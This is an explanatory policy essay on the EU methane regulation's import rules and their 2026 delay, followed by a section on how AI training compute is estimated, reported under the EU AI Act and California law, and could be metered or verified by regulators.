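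The delay hinders a comparison that could be informative. A company that used 2024 data for both its August 2025 and February 2026 reports would have calculated the same year's emissions twice, perhaps with generic factors the first time and with measurements or specific factors the second. Any difference would come from the method, not from repairs or changes in output. Without the database, researchers have to collect these pairs of reports from national authorities' websites. Even a complete set would leave out emissions from sources that aren't on the source lists. Devon and Cheniere found several times more methane only when they measured whole sites, and European operators don't have to report site-level measurements until February 2027.

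## The EU import rules: equivalence, proof and postponement

The measuring duties of Article 12 apply only inside the EU, but the EU imports 97% of its oil, 90% of its fossil gas and 70% of its hard coal, according to the recitals to the 2024 law. Europe emits only about 6% of the methane that human activity releases worldwide, according to the same recitals. If gas fields in Europe and abroad lost the same share of their output, nine-tenths of the methane from producing the EU's gas would escape in other countries.

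The EU can't inspect wells in Texas or Algeria, but it can set conditions for companies that import gas, so Articles 27 to 29 place duties on importers. A law that covered only European producers would have made them pay for measurements that their foreign competitors could skip. Many exporting countries had no methane rules for their producers and had not sent the UN a full inventory, so importers would have to ask for figures that no government had required.

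### From information to a limit

The first duty has applied since 5 May 2025. Importers must tell their national authority each year what their suppliers do to measure and reduce methane, for example whether they survey equipment for leaks or restrict venting. An importer that can't get this information must explain why and describe how it tried to get it.

Article 28 goes further and, in the 2024 text, would require importers to show from 1 January 2027 that their fuel comes from producers subject to monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV) measures equivalent to the EU's own. This requirement, called MRV equivalence, concerns how well a producer measures its emissions, not how much it emits. A field that loses 5% of its gas can pass if its operator measures and reports the loss properly.

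Article 29 covers the emissions themselves. By 5 August 2028, importers and EU producers would report the methane intensity of the fuel they sell, using a method that the Commission has to publish a year earlier. From 5 August 2030, the intensity would have to stay below a maximum. The Commission has to study the effects of different limits, including on energy supply, by August 2029, and then set separate limits for oil, gas and coal. Only these limits would require foreign producers to emit less to keep selling to Europe.

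How strictly the duties apply depends on the date of the supply contract. The legislators concluded that they couldn't impose new clauses on existing contracts, so they set the cutoff at 4 August 2024, the day the law came into force. For an older contract, the importer must make "all reasonable efforts" to obtain equivalent measures, perhaps by amending the contract, and report the results every year. A renewed contract counts as new, even if the renewal is automatic.

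| Contract for imported gas | Proof of MRV equivalence | Intensity report | Intensity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in 2023 | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts | Only if renewed after 5 August 2030 |
| Signed in 2025 | Required | Required | Only if renewed after 5 August 2030 |
| Signed in September 2030 | Required | Required | Applies |

Under the terms in the last column, a 20-year contract signed in July 2030 would escape the limit until 2050, so buyers and sellers have a reason to sign long contracts shortly before the deadline. Importers who buy single cargoes on the spot market have no such protection, since each purchase is presumably a new contract.

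### Two routes to equivalence

An importer can rely on the producer or on the producer's country. If it relies on the producer, the producer's monitoring and reporting must either be equivalent to Article 12's requirements or reach Level 5 of OGMP 2.0, the UN-backed voluntary scheme for oil and gas. An independent third party must also verify the results to a standard equivalent to the EU's. For coal, which OGMP doesn't cover, the measurements must match the EU's rules for its own mines.

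Level 5 therefore satisfies only half of the test, because a producer that has reconciled its inventory with site-level measurements still needs a verifier. OGMP membership is not enough, and neither is the Gold Standard, which a company can earn before it reaches Level 5. Still, the reference to Level 5 gives the voluntary scheme a commercial value it didn't have before, because a producer can do the work once and use it for both OGMP and the EU rules.

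Under the second route, importers don't have to prove MRV equivalence for fuel from a country whose rules the Commission has formally recognised as equivalent. The country must require source-level and site-level quantification, regular reports and independent verification, and must supervise and enforce these requirements. Either the country or the Commission can start the procedure. The Commission cannot grant recognition if doing so would help anyone get around EU sanctions, and it can withdraw recognition if the country fails to meet the conditions, "in law or in practice", for at least 12 months.

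The United States would have trouble qualifying for equivalence. EPA's 2024 reporting rule counts emissions source by source and doesn't require every operator to check the results against a measurement of the whole site. EPA has also proposed suspending the rule for most of the industry. American gas therefore has to qualify producer by producer, at least for now.

Outsiders will find it harder to check a foreign producer than a European one, because national authorities must publish EU operators' reports but keep importers' proof confidential. Satellite detection partly makes up for this. The Commission had to set up a mechanism by February 2026 for alerting governments to very large releases, and a public monitoring tool by August 2026 that shows where they occur. But Article 28 doesn't link these detections to equivalence. If a satellite detects a large plume over a verified gas field,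 the Commission asks the country for an explanation, and the importer's proof remains valid.

### One cargo from the Gulf Coast

The producer route is simple if a buyer takes gas directly from one field. But most American LNG that reaches Europe comes from plants that liquefy gas drawn from a pipeline network. Many producers feed that network, and the plants buy some of the gas from traders who may not know who produced it.

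Suppose that a tanker loads 70,000 tonnes of gas at a plant on the Gulf Coast and that, with illustrative numbers, the gas came from these suppliers:

| Supplier | Gas, tonnes | Methane emitted per tonne of gas | Methane, tonnes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer A, Marcellus | 28,000 | 5 kg | 140 | Level 5, verified |
| Producer B, Permian | 24,500 | 30 kg | 735 | Emission factors |
| Traders at a hub | 17,500 | 20 kg | 350 | None |
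| **Total** | **70,000** | **17.5 kg** | **1,225** | |

Nobody can separate the molecules once they have mixed. At best, the importer could ask the plant for a list of everything it bought that month and divide each supplier's gas among the month's cargoes, but the traders' gas would still have no identified producer. Even knowing every supplier would not be enough, because Article 28 requires the contract to cover only gas under equivalent measures, and 60% of the gas here does not meet that requirement.

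In July 2026 the Commission recommended that national authorities accept two kinds of evidence that don't depend on following the gas itself. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *EU Methane Regulation*, LNG from the United States had become a key difficulty by then.

The first kind is "trace and claim", in which the methane data follow each sale of the gas from the producer through the traders to the importer. Producer A's verified data would pass with its 28,000 tonnes to the plant and then to the European buyer. For the other 42,000 tonnes, the plant would need to buy gas that also comes with verified data. If it bought from a Producer C in Ohio with verified emissions of 10 kg per tonne, the cargo would on paper account for 560 tonnes of methane, 140 from Producer A and 420 from Producer C.

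The tanker may still carry much the same gas as before, because Permian gas still flows into the same pipelines and Producer B sells to someone else. Trace and claim links the data to the purchase, since the plant paid Producer C for gas, but not to the physical gas. If any trader in the chain fails to pass on the documents, the importer can be left without proof.

Certification also removes the need to trace the chain of sales. An independent provider certifies that a given quantity of gas from a named site met the requirements, and the importer obtains the certificate without tracing any delivery. In the example, the importer could obtain certificates for 70,000 tonnes of Producer A's output, including gas that A sold to households in Pennsylvania. The cargo's reported methane would fall to 350 tonnes, although its actual suppliers emitted 1,225 tonnes.

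If every buyer had to report, another buyer would report the missing 875 tonnes. The households in Pennsylvania burned gas whose clean record now belongs to a European importer, so they would have to count the dirtier gas instead. But no European law applies to them, so no one counts the 875 tonnes. Importers can also pick the cleanest sites, much as Australian coal mines could pick the method with the lower result.

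Mondaq lists conditions that limit the abuse. The documents must name the production site, the period and the quantity. Importers may claim them only once, and a record must prevent double claims. The provider must be independent of producers and suppliers. The country of origin on the documents must match the fuel's, so a certificate from a Norwegian platform can't cover an American cargo. But a certificate from the Marcellus can still cover gas from the Permian, where Barkley and colleagues found much higher losses.

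For MRV equivalence, these inaccuracies do limited harm. The aim at that stage is to get producers to measure, and selling certificates pays for measurement wherever the gas goes. But Europe may need fewer certificates than producers can already supply. OGMP 2.0 put 13% of American oil and gas production at Level 5 in 2024. If European importers buy less than that share of the country's output, and verifiers approve the reports, certificates from these producers could cover every American cargo the importers buy without any other producer changing anything.

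An intensity limit would be easier to defeat this way. Importers could meet it entirely by pairing average gas with certificates for clean gas, while producers at the dirtiest fields sold to other buyers. If the EU still accepts certificates at that stage, the limit will cut emissions only if demand for clean gas exceeds the existing supply.

### How much fuel was at risk

Two consultancies reached very different conclusions about whether importers could comply in 2027, according to UA.News' *EU delays methane requirements for oil and gas importers by two years*, which summarises reporting by Politico. In March, the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers presented a study in which Wood Mackenzie estimated that the rules put up to 87% of the EU's oil imports and 43% of its gas imports at risk of non-compliance. EDF funded a study by the Norwegian consultancy Rystad, which concluded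 that there would be more than enough compliant supply. The Commission rejected Wood Mackenzie's assessment. Its officials thought the rules were clear enough and that national governments had been slow to prepare.

Both sponsors wanted a particular answer. The producers' association was asking for a delay, and EDF has campaigned for methane rules for many years. But the two findings may not contradict each other. Wood Mackenzie's percentages concern the fuel the EU imports, while Rystad's conclusion concerns the supply that would meet the requirements. Most of today's suppliers could fail to meet them even if the world produced enough compliant oil for Europe to switch to. It would then matter how quickly and at what price importers could change suppliers.

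Much also depends on what counts as proof. OGMP's latest figures imply that about 84% of world oil and gas production has not reached Level 5. Accepting only Level 5 production that the importer can trace could easily produce a figure of around 87% for oil. Accepting certificates from anywhere in the country of origin would make far more fuel usable. Wood Mackenzie's results came out four months before the Commission recommended accepting certificates, so they are a poor guide to the situation after July.

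The 87% also doesn't mean that Europe would have lost this oil, and a sudden shortage because of missing certificates was unlikely. The law doesn't order anyone to turn back a tanker without papers. It makes importers liable to the same kinds of penalty as European operators, including fines of up to 20% of turnover, but authorities may not impose these penalties where doing so would endanger the energy supply.

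The danger was more believable for new contracts. A company deciding whether to sign for ten years of gas has to consider the worst fine it might face, and "endanger the security of energy supply" is too vague a protection to rely on. Mondaq reports that importers complained that uncertainty about compliance and enforcement had become a material obstacle to signing or renewing contracts. Clear rules would have reduced that risk as much as a delay would.

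### From softer penalties to a two-year delay

The Commission first tried to keep the start date. It issued two recommendations to member states on 20 July 2026, after the war between Iran, the United States and Israel had closed the Strait of Hormuz and forced Europe to compete for scarce oil and gas. *Commission provides clarity on how to effectively implement EU rules* (European Commission, 2026) presents the recommendations as a way to prevent the law from becoming a barrier to imports.

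One recommendation covered certification and trace-and-claim. The other advised countries to suspend penalties from 2027 through 2029 while leaving all the duties in place. Companies could still face sanctions for deliberate fraud, according to an EU official cited in the Dow Jones report *EU will nach US-Druck Methan-Regeln lockern* (Mackrael, 2026).

The Commission also disclosed that most member states had not yet set penalties for breaches of the law, although they were supposed to notify it of their rules by August 2025. Importers therefore could not calculate what a breach would cost them.

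Recommendations don't bind national governments. Mondaq's *Regulation Of Methane Emissions In The Oil And Gas Industry* points out that countries could therefore treat importers differently depending on where the fuel enters the EU. If one country followed the advice and its neighbour did not, a company with terminals in both would land its undocumented gas in the first and sell it in the second. Importers who wanted certainty still had reason to ask for a change in the law.

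In October they got a proposal for one. As Bonini (2026), in *Methane*, reported on 14 October, the Commission formally proposed to postpone the import rules by one year. The two legislative bodies then argued over the length:

- The Council of national governments accepted one year on 6 November, according to the Council of the EU's *Methane regulation* (2026). Arab News' *EU countries, Parliament agree to delay methane regulation by two years* (2026) adds that governments wanted the option of two further one-year delays if the Commission couldn't show that everything was ready.
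- Parliament voted for three years, by 341 to 225, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament backs methane rules deadline for fossil imports*. It also wanted to give European oil and gas operators three more years before their first site-level measurements, and to deny any extra time to fuel from countries under EU import sanctions.

Negotiators agreed on two years on 19 November, after seven hours of talks. The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* gives the terms:

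| Duty | 2024 text | Deal of 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual information about suppliers | 5 May 2025 | Already applies |
| MRV equivalence | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Intensity reports, importers and EU producers | 5 August 2028 | 5 August 2030 |
| Intensity limit for new contracts | 5 August 2030 | Not among the reported changes |

The reported changes don't include the longer deadlines for European operators either, so their first reports with site-level measurements still seem to be due in February 2027. If so, European companies will have to measure whole sites at least two years before importers have to show that foreign companies do.

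Parliament approved the deal the following week by 341 votes to 224, with 31 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* reports that importers will have until May 2030 to show that their newer contracts comply. This is well over a year after the duty begins.

The change was not yet law in early December. The Council still had to formally endorse the text, and the EU had to publish it in its Official Journal. According to Європейська правда's *Новий термін для метану* (2026), a 2 December article on a Ukrainian news site, the amendment was expected to take effect before the end of the month. If it doesn't, the old duty will start on 1 January 2027, and fines will be suspended only where governments follow the July advice.

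The postponement makes most of that advice unnecessary, because importers will have no duty to breach in 2027 or 2028. If the Commission leaves the recommendation as it is, importers would have to comply in 2029, but countries would be advised not to fine them that year if they don't.

### What happens to the intensity limit

The 2024 law gave the Commission time to learn from data before setting a limit. Importers would report intensities in August 2028, the Commission would assess possible limits by August 2029, and the limit would apply a year later. With reporting moved to August 2030 and the other dates unchanged, the first intensity reports would be due on the day the limit takes effect, so the Commission would have to assess possible limits without them. The law sets no date for choosing the limit values, but to have them ready in time, the Commission would have to choose them without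 the reports too.

The Commission could use OGMP data or satellite estimates to set the limit, but neither covers all suppliers well. OGMP's Level 5 assets have unusually low emissions, so a limit based on them could exclude most of the world's production, while one based on global estimates might be so loose that nearly every supplier passes. The Commission must also by law preserve the energy supply when it sets the limit, which would push it towards a looser one if the data are poor.

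The limit therefore seems likely to slip as well, whether or not the amendment moves its date. The Brussels Times' *COP31 collapse* says the caps are necessary to enforce emission cuts, and that nobody knows how much methane the law would have prevented without the delay. The reporting stages would cut emissions only indirectly, for example if a producer that measures its emissions finds leaks worth repairing.

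### Why the EU gave way

The official reason for the postponement was the energy crisis. The crisis was real, and importers warned that they might not find enough compliant fuel in a market that was already short. But it explains why the EU acted in the autumn of 2026 better than it explains why the EU needed to postpone the duty itself. Pressure to soften the rules began before the 2026 war. The Commission wrote that its July recommendations responded partly to discussions with energy ministers in December 2025. By July, it had also already addressed the danger to supply by advising countries not to impose fines.

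The United States and the oil and gas industry lobbied hard. UA.News reports that company executives raised the law at dozens of meetings with senior officials in Brussels and that the French company TotalEnergies also lobbied through national ministries. Mackrael notes that companies such as ExxonMobil import fuel through European subsidiaries and would have come under the rules directly. Two days before the deal, the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said he hoped for three years because the penalties posed too great a risk to American oil companies. After the deal, a spokesman for the producers' association said it was proud of its role.

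A lobby group has an interest in exaggerating its influence, and some governments had their own reasons for wanting a delay. Austria had called for a postponement, according to news.at's *EU-Parlament gibt grünes Licht für Aufschub von Klimaregeln*. Still, Parliament's first position was the three-year delay that Puzder wanted, while the Commission and the governments had settled on one year. The second year of the delay came from that bargain, not from any argument about the energy market. Euronews' *EU pushes methane rules back two years* (2026) attributes the result to industry pressure and to worries about security and affordability, which seems right.

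The opponents also had a good practical argument, because the EU wasn't ready. The Commission had not finished the legal acts needed to apply the law, most countries had no penalties, and the measurement standards had no deadline. Another concern was whether there would be enough verifiers, and the deal requires the Commission to check this in a review due by 1 January 2028. The governments' proposal tied any further delay to whether the Commission could show that implementation was ready, which suggests they took the problem seriously.

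An importer can't fairly be punished for failing to provide evidence if nobody has decided what evidence is acceptable. That would have justified a delay of about a year even in a calm market. It is a weaker argument for a two-year delay, because the July recommendations had already described acceptable evidence and the Commission controls much of the remaining work. Politics is also part of the reason the rules are unfinished, since a government that hopes for a postponement has little reason to set its penalties quickly.

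Critics on the left and among the Greens said that the industry had got what it wanted. The far-right Austrian FPÖ complained that two years were too few. The Commission defended the deal as a compromise that gives companies extra time and "preserves the overall ambition, integrity, and the scope" of the law. This is true of the text, but the same arguments could return at the January 2028 review, which comes a year before the new start date and must consider security of supply. Seb Kennedy, an LNG market analyst, doubted that the methane rules were ever likely to constrain supply and suggested that the EU might repeat the debate in 2029.

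### Whether exporters had begun to change

A rule can influence companies before it applies, since a producer that wants to sell gas to Europe in 2029 has to install equipment and hire survey crews earlier. The best evidence is the growth of OGMP 2.0, which had over 115 members with more than 35% of the world's oil and gas production when the EU wrote its law, and 164 members with 43% in late 2026. The share of production at Level 5 has more than doubled since 2024, and companies in Qatar, which sells LNG to Europe, plan to bring nearly all the country's output to that level by 2030.

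These figures fit the theory that exporters were preparing for Article 28, but they don't prove it. OGMP sets its members deadlines of its own, so many companies that joined early would have advanced anyway. Buyers in Japan and South Korea also ask about methane. Isolating the effect of the EU law would require comparing companies that sell to Europe with similar ones that don't, ideally before and after 2024. Some large exporters, such as Saudi Arabia, had no production in the partnership.

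Some governments have also started to write rules. Brazil's oil and gas regulator approved a public consultation on methane on 24 July 2026, four days after the Commission's recommendations. The second Mondaq briefing describes the two developments as parallel. The Brazilian work goes back to a national resolution in September 2024, which was followed by a preliminary study in 2025. The resolution came a month after the EU law took effect, but the Brazilian government had its own aim of decarbonising oil and gas production.

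Ukraine is a clearer case, but we can learn less from it about exporters in general, because a country that wants to join the EU would adopt the EU's methane rules even if it never sold the EU any gas. Ukraine has to adopt them as a condition of membership, and its national programme sets a deadline of the end of 2027. Європейська правда's *Нащо Євросоюз відклав дію Метанового регламенту і чому Україні не слід розслаблятися* (2026) reports that the state company Naftogaz has consulted the Commission since 2025 to prepare.

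In the United States, the rule influenced what companies asked for. Large producers and trade associations urged EPA to keep its reporting programme, partly because foreign buyers want official figures, and the US government lobbied the EU for more time. Neither response shows that any company measured emissions more carefully or repaired more leaks.

The first import reports could have supplied better evidence. Importers have had to describe their suppliers' methane measures since May 2025, so two rounds of answers should have existed by 2026. Researchers could have compared them to find suppliers that had started surveying for leaks or measuring whole sites. The law also required the Commission to publish profiles of importers and foreign producers by 5 August 2026, using its public database, but that database was behind schedule. Nobody can yet attribute a measured fall in any exporter's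 emissions to the import rules. Producers that paid for Level 5 to sell to Europe now face two more years of competition from producers that waited.

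## How AI training compute is reported, and what metering it would mean

European gas operators now have to measure the methane they release. AI developers have legal duties that depend on how many arithmetic operations it takes to train a model (its training compute), but they may still report an estimate. The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Training a large model takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

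### Why governments ask about compute

Lawmakers want the strictest duties to fall on the most capable models, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers know how much compute a model will use before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe compute as an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one for now. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

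Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence.

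The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the provider estimated it. Providers also keep technical documentation, which, under the annex reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers the compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office, the Commission's department for these models, can ask to see the documentation, but the Act doesn't require providers to publish it.

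The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

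President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold, as does New York's RAISE Act. Toward this threshold, California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

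In California, the training compute figure mainly determines which companies the law covers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* lists duties to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. Most of these duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

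A threshold needs much less accurate reporting than a charge per tonne. A developer that reports 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is above both limits even if the true figure is half that. Accuracy matters for models close to a limit, and the EU's limit may move. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 and gave energy reporting lower priority.

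### What the Commission accepts as an estimate

Providers may use any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions. A provider that estimates 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ without breaking the accuracy rule or notifying anyone.

Some estimating is unavoidable because the European Commission wants the figure before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider should closely monitor its actual compute use during training and for as long as it develops the model. This is the closest the guidelines come to requiring metering, but they don't specify what instrument or log to use.

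They are more specific about what to count. Providers count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as the main run, fine-tuning and generating training data that isn't public. If a company generates 100 samples of text and trains on the best 10, it counts the computing for all 100. Providers can leave out safety tests, exploratory research, experiments whose results they discard, and recomputation, in which a chip repeats part of a calculation because storing the result would take too much memory.

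The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) called for standard methods and noted that compute is hard to estimate for models with complex architectures.

### Two formulas, tried on DeepSeek-V3

One method starts from the model:

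$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

*P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce its output. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six.

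The other method starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* their running time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of one chip and *U* the utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough figures to try both. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion parameters for each token. The first formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a third of the EU threshold.

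V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but it is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a small part of the model. Entering all 671 billion would therefore overstate the training compute, giving 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU threshold. The Commission's version of the formula refers to the total number of parameters, but it is meant for dense models, which use all of them for every token.

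DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. If the H800 has the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 989 trillion operations a second, the chips could have done 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed. The formula and the hardware estimate agree if utilisation was about 33%. Counting only the main run's 2.664 million hours gives 35%.

This agreement shows that DeepSeek's figures are compatible. If the match had required 120%, at least one of them would have been wrong. But it doesn't verify them, because 33% is just the value that makes them agree. The report's other figures are also consistent. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, so 14.8 trillion would take 55 days, in line with its claim of less than two months. Such checks can catch a careless mistake, but a company that invented its figures could easily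 make them consistent.

### Utilisation works like an emission factor

An outsider who learns only the chip-hours has to assume a utilisation, just as an inventory compiler with a count of valves needs a standard leak rate. The chip-hours are the activity data, and peak speed times utilisation is the factor that converts them. For DeepSeek-V3, the assumption changes the result considerably:

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated training compute |
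|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 33% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 90% | 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The Commission assumes 50% utilization in its worked examples. For V3, this would overstate compute by half relative to the parameter formula, slightly more than the 30% margin allows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives an even wider range for real chips than the table does, from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software.

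The choice of peak speed adds to the uncertainty. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which this generation of chips has about twice the peak speed. The Commission counts operations equally, whatever their precision. Combining the 8-bit peak with 50% utilisation would give 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the figure from the parameter formula and just under the EU threshold.

A fixed factor also misrepresents efficiency improvements. If engineers rewrite their software so that the same training run takes half as many chip-hours, the amount of arithmetic stays the same, but an estimate that assumes a standard utilisation of 50% falls by half.

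Developers don't need a standard value for utilisation because they know how many tokens their cluster processes per second and can calculate their own, much as a gas company can derive an emission factor from its own valves. But that calculation uses the parameter formula, so a developer that then reports both figures has made only one estimate.

Training compute is also easier to measure than methane emissions. A storage tank can leak for months without anyone knowing, but a developer can count the steps in a training run. A careful developer is therefore unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten about a run it has listed. The larger risk is that it omits some computing, such as months of fine-tuning or the generation of training data. Early methane inventories similarly omitted some sources.

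### One training run or everything a company spends

The DeepSeek report also gave a total training cost of $5.576 million, which the company calculated by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3, many people took this figure as proof that the company had matched American models for under $6 million. Sceptics replied that it must have spent far more on chips, staff and experiments.

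Both claims could be true because they covered different things. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* stated that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure was also based on the price of renting the chips. Buying all 2,048 at an illustrative $30,000 each would have cost $61 million, eleven times as much, although DeepSeek would still have owned them after the run.

The figure nonetheless came into general use. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million for DeepSeek with roughly $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o and calls DeepSeek cost-efficient. The comparison is fair only if the $100 million also covers just the chips for one final run. The paper also attributes the 2.788 million hours to a version of V3 from March 2025. DeepSeek published that number in December 2024, so it can't include any training done for the newer version.

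An outside estimate can contradict a company's claim only if both cover the same activities. Evidence that DeepSeek owned far more than 2,048 chips wouldn't show that it used more than that to train V3. Treating it as if it did would be like comparing the emissions measured on a flight over a whole gas basin with the inventory for one well pad.

DeepSeek's narrow boundary is nearly right for the EU threshold, because exploratory research doesn't count towards it. But DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning models to help train V3, and the 5,000 chip-hours it lists for the final stage of training may not include the compute used to generate training data with R1. Under the Commission's guidelines, that compute would count towards V3's total if the data is unpublished, though the compute used to train R1 wouldn't.

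### What a regulator could meter

Data centres already keep several kinds of record that could replace an assumed utilisation or check a reported total:

| Record | What it contains | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip activity counters | Operations done, or time the arithmetic units were busy | Includes recomputation and other work that the law leaves out |
| Cluster job logs | Which chips ran which job, and for how long | The developer labels the jobs, and chips may have worked slowly |
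| Cloud bills | Chip-hours sold to a customer | Includes idle chips, and omits any that the developer owns or rents elsewhere |
| Facility power | Electricity used by the whole site | Doesn't separate training from other work |

Counters on the chips are the most direct way to measure training compute. Engineers use them to find slow code, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists them among the ways to count FLOP. But the counters include repeated operations, or recomputation, which the Commission's rules leave out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. By the same ratio, a model that used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the Commission's rules would show 1.2 × 10²⁵ on the counters, apparently above the threshold.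 Somebody would have to subtract the repeated operations, probably relying on the developer's description of its own software.

The choice of counter an inspector reads also matters. One common counter, "GPU utilisation", shows the share of time a chip was running any program. It can be close to 100% even if the chip spends most of that time waiting for data.

Job logs connect chip-hours to a particular run. DeepSeek presumably got its 2.788 million hours from records of this kind. But the developer writes the labels, so a run labeled "experiment 41" could be a discarded test or a stage in training the final model.

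Cloud bills are good evidence of chip-hours for developers that rent chips, because the cloud provider has to charge the right amount and usually has no reason to understate its customer's use. The bills don't include utilisation, so converting chip-hours into FLOP requires either the developer's data or a standard factor.

Power meter readings are hard to fake, but converting them to compute raises the same problem. Suppose each of DeepSeek's 2,048 chips accounted for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site would draw about 2.9 megawatts, and the whole training run would use 3.9 million kilowatt-hours. Converting that to compute requires a figure for FLOP per kilowatt-hour, which again depends on how well the software uses the chips. Power is still useful to measure because it limits how much computing a site can do, and outsiders can estimate a site's power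 without the company's help.

### Adding up the uses of a data centre

Operators that report methane reconcile the total emissions from their individual sources with a measurement of the whole site. Researchers have proposed a similar comparison for chips, called compute accounting. A data centre's operator declares everything its chips did over a period, and an inspector checks samples by rerunning parts of the work. The inspector then compares the verified total with the most computation all the chips could have done in that period.

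Suppose an operator runs 10,000 H800 chips for 90 days. At full speed, the chips could do 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator proves that 85% of the chip-hours went to answering users' questions and to training runs it has declared. At 50% utilisation, the other 15% could have supplied 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too little for a secret run above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. At 90%, it could have supplied 1.04 × 10²⁵, just enough. The inspector has to settle on the highest realistic utilisation or get the operator to account for more of the chip-hours.

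Without such checks, a developer could lie about the split. In an example from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a company says 80% of its data centre answers queries and 20% trains models, when the whole site is working on one large training run. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, so a cloud provider could detect such a run from the network connections. It is harder to catch a company that divides one long run into several and declares them as unrelated projects.

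*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of compute accounting as medium, on a timescale of less than a year. It lists recomputation as one difficulty, because the declared total won't match the operations the chips performed.

### Proposals for meters that an inspector could trust

Ordinary logs are enough if the developer is honest, or if an auditor can look at the rest of its records. Most of the research concerns the harder case where a company or government may be trying to cheat.

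Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early design with three parts. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, including data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, so that an inspector could confirm that this training would have produced the saved copies. Governments would also track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling.

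Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 2,048 of a company's 100,000 chips and left traces on each of them, checking about 145 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used. Random sampling works better for finding large training runs than for finding super-emitters, because a large run has to use many chips at once.

Shavit presented this as a high-level design with open problems. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them without the security features the design requires. Cryptographic methods that could prove what a chip had computed were far too slow for the largest models.

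*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure hardware that issues a receipt for each piece of work. A developer could combine its receipts to prove that it had not trained any model above a given limit, without revealing its trade secrets. The hardware could also enforce a limit. In one example, it stops a job at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a three-month delay then discourages the developer from restarting the same model as a "new" job.

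*Verifying International Agreements on AI* instead considers analog sensors outside the chip, so that inspectors wouldn't have to trust the chip's own electronics. The sensors would still need protection from tampering, and inspectors would have to rerun some of the declared work to interpret the readings.

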